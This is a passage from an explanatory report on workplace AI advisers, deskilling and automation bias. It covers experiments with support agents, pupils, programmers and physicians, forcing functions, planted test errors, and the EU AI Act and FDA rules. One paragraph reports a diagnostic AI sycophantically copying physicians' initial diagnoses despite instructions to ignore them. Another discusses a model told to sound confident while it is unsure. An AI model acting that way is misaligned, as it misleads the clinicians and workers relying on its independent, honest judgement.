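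*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Randomly chosen support agents got an assistant that drafts a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. As in the American company, weaker agents gained the most. Among the top fifth of agents, customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These agents used the assistant less than others did and were more sceptical of it, so they seem to have lost track of their conversations rather than trusted the assistant too much. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and when top performers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages.

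Across all agents, the assistant made chats faster and raised ratings but had no significant effect on how often customers came back within three days. Agents also replied faster later in the chat, when the assistant was no longer active. This isn't evidence of learning, because the assistant had helped them earlier in the same conversation and the experiment didn't test them without its help.

Replies at the American company also became more alike. The similarity in meaning between the best and weakest agents' messages was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it, on a scale where 1 is identical. That is a substantial change, given that an agent's own messages from before and after she got the tool scored only 0.67. The weakest agents' wording changed the most, so they probably moved towards the best agents' style. Agents' English also became more fluent, particularly in the Philippines.

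These results don't show that agents learned to write better, because the messages include text taken from the tool. Agents who copy from the same source will sound alike even if none of them has learned anything. Comparing what they wrote during outages would be a fairer test, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

### A model that depends on the people it advises

The tool's suggestions are good partly because it learned from experts' replies. If those experts now use its suggestions, later versions will learn from messages that earlier versions generated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that the tool may then become less effective at solving new problems.

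Suppose a change in tax law makes a familiar payroll answer wrong. Before the tool, a top agent might have spent an hour working out the new answer. If she still does, her chat becomes training data and helps thousands of other agents. But if she sends the suggested reply because it looks adequate, the next version is trained on one more example of the old answer. The tool makes no suggestion when it has too little data on a topic, but that doesn't help here because it has plenty of payroll data, all of it from before the change.

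Her pay may discourage her from doing the extra work. Managers estimated that bonuses for things like speed and resolution rate made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. An hour on one difficult chat costs her money, while most of the benefit goes to other agents. The researchers suggest paying people for what they contribute to the model. One manager told them that some contact centres already have skilled agents review suggestions and write better ones.

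The study found no decline in the tool during the rollout. Agents who received a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who received an earlier one. But the rollout took only months, and the expert agents had mostly built their skills without AI. Bainbridge similarly worried that automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand.

### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

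Two experiments outside frontline work tested people without AI soon after they had used it. In the first, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a secondary school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the design. In autumn 2023, about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that GPT Tutor used input from teachers and gave hints instead of direct answers.

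Pupils' practice scores improved by 48% with GPT Base and 127% with GPT Tutor, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. In the exam, which pupils took without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, who had never had a chatbot. Those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the textbook group.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fall to pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch". The result is close to never-skilling, since these pupils were learning the material for the first time. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left pupils no better at maths than a textbook did, which shows how little performance with an aid can reveal about learning. Only GPT Tutor had the teachers' input, and the two chatbots also differed in their hints, so the experiment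 doesn't show which feature prevented the harm.

### Programmers learning a new library

The second experiment is closer to learning on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

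The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation and is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.010). It was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers most need when AI writes their code.

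The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in that group finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Those without AI also ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably why they learned more.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people in the AI group had used the assistant, and sorted them into six patterns:

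| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
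| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, as good as the group without AI, while the 12 in the other rows averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show whether those who had delegated everything would have caught up or fallen further behind over several weeks of real work.

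### Other tests without the aid

Later experiments disagree about whether AI helps or harms unaided performance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Students with access to AI did better on a test taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. The gain lasted among those who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

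*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports the opposite overall result from randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI helped people while they had it, but once it was gone they did worse and gave up more often. The loss of persistence is worrying for frontline work, because a worker who expects an instant answer may stop trying when the system is down.

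Evidence from paid work is also mixed. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background used AI to do data science. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' new abilities didn't persist once they lost access to it. This dependence may not matter in the short term to an employer whose consultants always have AI, but it is a bigger problem if the consultants also have to judge whether the AI's work is right.

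### Attempts, reasons and feedback

These studies differ in what the AI left people to do. People seem more likely to learn when they attempt the task themselves, see the reason for the answer, and find out whether it worked.

Trying to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may help an agent learn because it shows her what she doesn't know. The programmers without AI had to try the task themselves, as did the seven who asked only about concepts. Pupils with GPT Base could copy the answer, while those with GPT Tutor got hints and still had to do some of the work. But an attempt may not be essential, since the two programmers with the highest scores let the assistant write the code and then studied it. Two people can't establish much, but their result fits the common experience of learning from a worked example.

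Someone who knows why an answer works can use it again in a different case. A support agent who copies "Can you check that caps lock is not on?" can easily see why it might solve a login problem, but she may not see why a suggested payroll setting works unless she opens the linked document.

Feedback is probably the support agents' main advantage. Customers reply during the chat, so an agent soon knows whether a suggestion helped, and she may see the same problem again that week. But she learns from feedback only if she works out what it means. The programmers who had the assistant repeatedly check or fix their code had the lowest scores. They also got feedback, in the form of error messages, but relied on the assistant to deal with it.

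This explanation is a hypothesis, because none of these studies varied the three conditions separately and the tasks ranged from school maths to customer service. It suggests that the support agents' results won't carry over to every frontline job. A care assistant who crushes a tablet on Robin's advice may see nothing go wrong for hours, and then blame the resident's illness. When feedback is this poor, it matters more that Robin gives reasons for its advice. If Robin answers only "no", she learns about one tablet, but if it adds that slow-release tablets must stay whole, she has a reason to check the next box for the words "slow-release" without asking Robin.

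## Rules and working practices meant to protect judgement

If the AI adviser Robin explains why slow-release tablets must stay whole, the care assistant still has to take in the explanation while eleven residents wait. Employers can change how she works with Robin so that she is more likely to notice a wrong answer or to keep the skill to manage without it. Few of these measures have been properly tested on people at work.

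| Measure | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the advice | Experiments with physicians, veterinary radiologists and online volunteers | Workers also reject more good advice |
| Advice only when needed | In use with Kenyan clinicians; no comparison with advice on every case | Workers may miss what the system misses |
| Training about AI errors | One comparison with students; a trial with doctors that had no untrained group | Staff time, and perhaps less use of good advice |
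| Planted test errors | Researchers use them to measure over-reliance; only proposed as a safeguard | Possible harm and lost trust |
| Scheduled work without the aid | Indirect evidence from endoscopists | No help from the aid on those days |
| Regular unaided assessment | Routine for airline pilots; only proposed for users of AI advisers | Staff time |

### Answering before the advice appears

A worker who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and gets some practice even if she then changes her mind. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person think.

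Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion on 199 volunteers from Mechanical Turk. The volunteers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some volunteers saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

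| | No AI | Advice straight away | Advice with a forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The devices reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so these figures imply that accuracy after correct advice fell from about 72% to 67%. The volunteers seem to have become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. The three devices did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay.

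When the AI's suggestions were wrong, volunteers tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. However, the average differences in liking and trust were small and could be due to chance. A later article, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), warns that too much friction can add to mental load and make people perform worse, which matters more on a medication round than in a 15-minute online task.

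Specialists responded similarly in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. When the AI flagged a finding, those who had answered first agreed 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. On findings that experts seldom dispute, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% versus 96%). The AI was more accurate than either group, so agreeing with it less often brought no overall gain.

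The radiologists who answered first later revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Having to commit to an answer may have made them defend it. The procedure didn't noticeably slow them down, though their times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a modest delay.

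### An AI second opinion that copies the first

Physicians were more willing than the veterinary radiologists to revise their answers in a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, published in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses first. In the other, physicians answered first, using ordinary references, then gave the AI their answers and received its view. The AI could also compare the two analyses and comment on each diagnosis. The radiologists had seen only a red triangle and a percentage, which gave them less reason to reconsider.

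Physicians who saw the AI's output before assessing the case (the AI-first group) scored 85%, and those who assessed it themselves first (the AI-second group) scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's output. Part of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again, because the trial had no group that took a second look without AI to compare them with. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). In the AI-second group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83 after the physicians saw the AI's output.

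This trial was a poor test of protection against wrong advice. The AI alone scored 87%, above the physicians' 75%, and nobody planted errors in its answers, so a procedure that makes people follow the AI more will usually look better. Answering first is supposed to help in the few cases where the AI is wrong, and an average over all cases mostly hides those cases.

The trial also exposed a fault in the AI-second design. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. The model had received the physician's answers, and instructing it to disregard them didn't always work. Software could prevent this sycophancy by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers. Robin could likewise answer the question about the tablet without being told that the care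 assistant already plans to crush it.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that physicians in the AI-second group thanked the AI more often and spoke to it more as they would to a person. The finding was exploratory, but it suggests that a procedure meant to protect judgement could also strengthen the impression that the AI is a colleague.

Some specialists still recommend answering before consulting the AI. Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University test of an AI tool for detecting swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans. The tool helped expert radiologists find them but often flagged harmless blurs as dangerous. The Duke team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully before consulting the tool. This is sensible for a tool with many false alarms, especially if the hospital also wants its radiologists to stay in practice. None of these experiments measured whether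 answering first preserves skill.

### Advice only when needed

An assistant that comments only when it detects a problem saves workers the time and attention needed to read a comment on every routine decision. They may also take the remaining comments more seriously. AI Consult's coloured signals work on this principle. But workers may treat the absence of a warning as reassurance.

A warning threshold can affect which findings radiologists report. In Fogliato's experiment, a red triangle appeared when the AI was at least 60% confident in a finding. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same just below and just above the threshold, and both groups could see the percentage, so the triangle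 probably caused much of the jump.

Relying on Robin's silence can be reasonable and still cause errors of omission. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 medicines the care assistant gives would clash dangerously with another, that Robin warns about 95 of these clashes, and that she would catch 80 by herself. If she keeps checking, and her misses are unrelated to Robin's, they both miss only one clash. If she leaves the checking to Robin, five are missed. That is far fewer than the 20 she would miss alone, but she would have caught four of the five by checking. If Robin stops working without her noticing, no one is checking for clashes.

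A tool's silence can also mean different things. The support agents' tool made no suggestion when it had too little data, so its silence meant that the agent should take more care. A medicine checker's silence would usually mean that it had found nothing wrong. Designers can at least show whether the system has checked, couldn't check or is offline, so that workers know when they have to do the check themselves.

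### Training and planted errors

Training about AI errors gives workers a reason to doubt fluent answers and, ideally, shows them where to look for mistakes. In the best test of such training, it helped Skitka's students resist wrong instructions but didn't help them notice events that the system failed to announce. The trained doctors in Pakistan still followed planted errors. A short course is worth having but isn't enough by itself. Robin's users would probably benefit more from practising on the tablets that Robin gets wrong than from hearing that AI can make mistakes.

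An employer could continue this training on the job by occasionally planting a wrong answer in an adviser's replies and then telling the worker whether she had caught it. Airport security already does something similar, inserting images of fictional weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners alert. The planted errors would remind workers to keep checking and show the employer how often they follow wrong advice.

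To estimate how often one worker follows wrong advice, within about 15 percentage points either way, the employer would need roughly 43 planted errors. At one error per worker each week, collecting that many answers would take ten months from one person but just over two weeks from a team of 20. The method is therefore better for testing the system and the training than for ranking individuals. Ranking would also give workers a reason to reject advice just to be safe, much as Burger King's scoring gave Vasquez a reason to follow a script.

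An employer that tests staff by planting errors in the adviser's answers should not plant one about medicines during a real medication round, because the care assistant might act on it before anyone could stop her. The employer could use a practice case instead, though she would then be expecting a test. Giving restaurant staff the wrong number of bacon strips would do little harm, even during real work. The employer should tell staff that it plants errors, because they might otherwise lose trust in the adviser when they found out. Even if told, some may start rejecting right answers, so the employer should also measure how often this happens.

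### Working and testing without the aid

Scheduled work without the aid is the most direct way to keep a skill in use, and aviation's guidance on hand-flying is based on the same idea. Outside aviation, the closest evidence comes from endoscopists who worked both with and without AI. The Japanese and Polish results differ, and neither study had a group that used AI all the time, so neither shows how much the unaided work helped.

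Switching off an aid so that staff can practise can harm patients. The pooled trials suggest that a detection aid finds adenomas in 81 more patients per 1,000. If so, switching it off for one colonoscopy in ten would mean finding them in about eight fewer patients per 1,000 overall. A clinic could avoid this by having endoscopists practise on recorded videos. In a nursing home, the care assistant could decide whether each tablet is safe to crush and then check with Robin before acting. She would get practice and still have the protection of a check, though people may think less carefully when they know a check is coming.

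Unaided assessments measure a skill but do little to maintain it. They are mainly useful for showing an employer who needs practice and whether new staff ever learned the job. A useful test would focus on the thinking the adviser has taken over, such as recognising a slow-release tablet or working out why a drink machine has stopped. It would also include cases where the adviser is wrong, because a worker who does well alone may still defer to a confident wrong answer. As in research on deskilling, the employer also needs a baseline or a comparison group to interpret the scores.

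Testing 50 workers for half an hour twice a year takes 50 paid hours a year. An employer may find this easier to justify than frequent days without the aid. But workers who do badly will need practice, which adds to the cost, and they will have good reason to dread the test if a poor score leads to fewer shifts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers some workplace AI advisers much more closely than others, because it puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee these systems be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. It calls this tendency automation bias and mentions systems that give recommendations in particular.

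The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose. Annex III lists uses that include recruiting, promoting or dismissing workers, allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating their performance. It also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A medical AI assistant is generally high-risk if it counts as a medical device, or as a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's approval under the product rules. Much software that helps diagnose or treat individual patients meets these conditions. A chatbot that only retrieves staff rotas or recipes is not normally high-risk.

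If Patty were used in Europe, answering questions about bacon would probably not count as high-risk, but scoring individual workers' friendliness probably would. Article 14 would then require safeguards against managers trusting the scores too much, but it would do little to protect a cook who trusts a wrong recipe. The Act also bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices, so a score for vocal warmth might be illegal.

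Employers who use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace. Authority and support may matter more than awareness, since a worker who knows about automation bias but has no time to check the system's advice, or gets into trouble for disagreeing with it, will probably follow it.

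The Act makes the provider, the company that supplies the system, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments on training and wording support that criticism. A provider could easily claim compliance by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the user manual, but that would probably change little.

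These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| | Date the duties start |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems, such as tools that evaluate workers | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review) |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

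Other high-risk systems already in use when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer that installs a scoring tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the duties applying. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model while keeping the same name and voice would count as a significant change.

The regulation also does not count systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. This could matter for an assistant that explains how to use hospital equipment, because its supplier might describe it as a convenience while nurses rely on it for settings that affect patients.

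Whatever the level of risk, employers and suppliers must take measures to support the development of their staff's "AI literacy", or understanding of AI. Before the 2026 amendments, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. The amendments say that nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. A single online course might satisfy the law. For many ordinary workplace AI advisers, this is the only rule in the Act that relates to over-reliance.

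### US guidance on clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly, partly because of automation bias. It considered the bias more likely when software gives a single specific answer rather than a list of options, and when the clinician has little time to decide.

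The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. Under its revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Supporters can argue that adding poor alternatives to a sound recommendation helps nobody. But the software's developer would be deciding that only one option is appropriate, and the clinician might need to question that judgement.

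The evidence for the earlier preference for lists is also mixed. Radiologists in Spitzer's experiment followed wrong diagnoses more often when the AI listed five options, so offering alternatives does not guarantee independent judgement. Having the time and evidence to check a diagnosis seems to matter more than how many options the clinician sees.

### Developers' rules and employers' instructions

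AI developers have published their own rules about dependence. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts forms of reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection", such as asking for a piece of code with no wish to learn how to write it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, says that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Its section on users' ties to other people deals more with isolation and emotional reliance than with job skills.

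Anthropic's test works well for a person who chooses her own tools, but at work the employer chooses them. A restaurant chain may be happy for its crew to depend on Patty for every recipe, because staff turnover is high and training costs money. A worker who hopes to become a manager, or to take her skills to another job, might not endorse that dependence. The model usually has no information about whether the worker asking has such plans.

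Both companies let businesses set a model's tone and restrict its topics. Suppose Robin's employer instructs it to reply in one sentence, sound confident and always stay on script. The care assistant asks whether she may crush a tablet. The right reply may be to ask whether the tablet is slow-release, but a model with those instructions is more likely to answer yes or no. If it is unsure, it can't say so without breaking its instructions, and if the script doesn't cover the tablet, it may give the script's nearest answer.

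Short replies are useful on a busy shift, and the longer explanations in Steyvers's experiment didn't help people spot wrong answers. The instruction to sound confident is harder to defend, because wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. A script is helpful if it makes Robin read out the approved guidance word for word, but dangerous if it stops Robin from referring the worker to a pharmacist.

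In both documents, developers also ask models to be honest about uncertainty, which offers some protection here. But a model may not follow its developer's published rules in every reply. An employer can test this by putting the same few hundred questions to the assistant with and without its house instructions, then counting the wrong answers, missing warnings and failures to ask for a necessary detail.

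### When a human check makes things worse

Critics of all these measures can argue that a human check wastes time and lowers accuracy when the system is better than the worker. In Everett's trial, physicians who followed the AI-second procedure took 92 seconds longer per case than those who saw the AI's view first, and neither group scored higher than the AI alone. Medical Economics reports a study in which an OpenAI model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. It also reports a comparison in which a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, though the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

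The argument can be made exact. Let *p* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *d* the share of wrong answers that the worker corrects, and *s* the share of right answers that she spoils. Her check raises accuracy only if

(1 − *p*) × *d* > *p* × *s*

On the questions where some Los Angeles caseworkers saw wrong suggestions, caseworkers corrected 18.5% of the wrong suggestions (*d*) and spoiled 27.1% of the right ones (*s*). At those rates, using their own judgement would beat copying the chatbot only if the chatbot was right less than about 41% of the time. If a system is right 98% of the time, a worker who corrects half of its errors can spoil no more than about one right answer in 100 without doing worse than copying it. Few of the people in these experiments came close to that.

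Defenders of human checks reply that the severity of errors matters as well as overall accuracy, because some rare failures do far more harm than the mistakes a worker introduces. If a worker wrongly changes ten harmless answers about yoghurt but stops one fatal overdose, the residents are better off. A fault in a shared system can also reach every workplace on the same day, whereas people who judge for themselves tend to make different mistakes at different times.

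Rare outages are a weak reason to preserve workers' unaided skill unless mistakes during them could be serious. Suppose an assistant raises accuracy by 10 percentage points while it works, but the resulting loss of skill lowers accuracy by 20 points whenever it is down. If it is down 1% of the time, it adds about 9.9 correct answers per 100 and loses 0.2. Outages matter more in a nursing home, which can't stop giving medicines, than in a restaurant, which can stop selling shakes for an afternoon. The same skill may also help workers notice wrong answers while the assistant is running, which is more valuable if such answers are common or dangerous.

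Accountability is a reason to keep a person in charge even when they don't improve average accuracy. A resident's family can ask a care assistant why she crushed a tablet, and somebody with authority can correct the mistake. But her presence doesn't make the system safe. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". If the care assistant has no time to check the AI's advice and no authority to refuse it, she is blamed for mistakes she had no real control over.

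Both sides could accept a narrower check. The care assistant's employer could require her to look for "swallow whole" on the box of every tablet she means to crush, and let her rely on Robin's advice about the yoghurt. This takes only a few seconds and will seldom make her reject a right answer. The critics' figures come mostly from people weighing the system's judgement against their own, and a worker who can check independent evidence, such as the label, can do much better.
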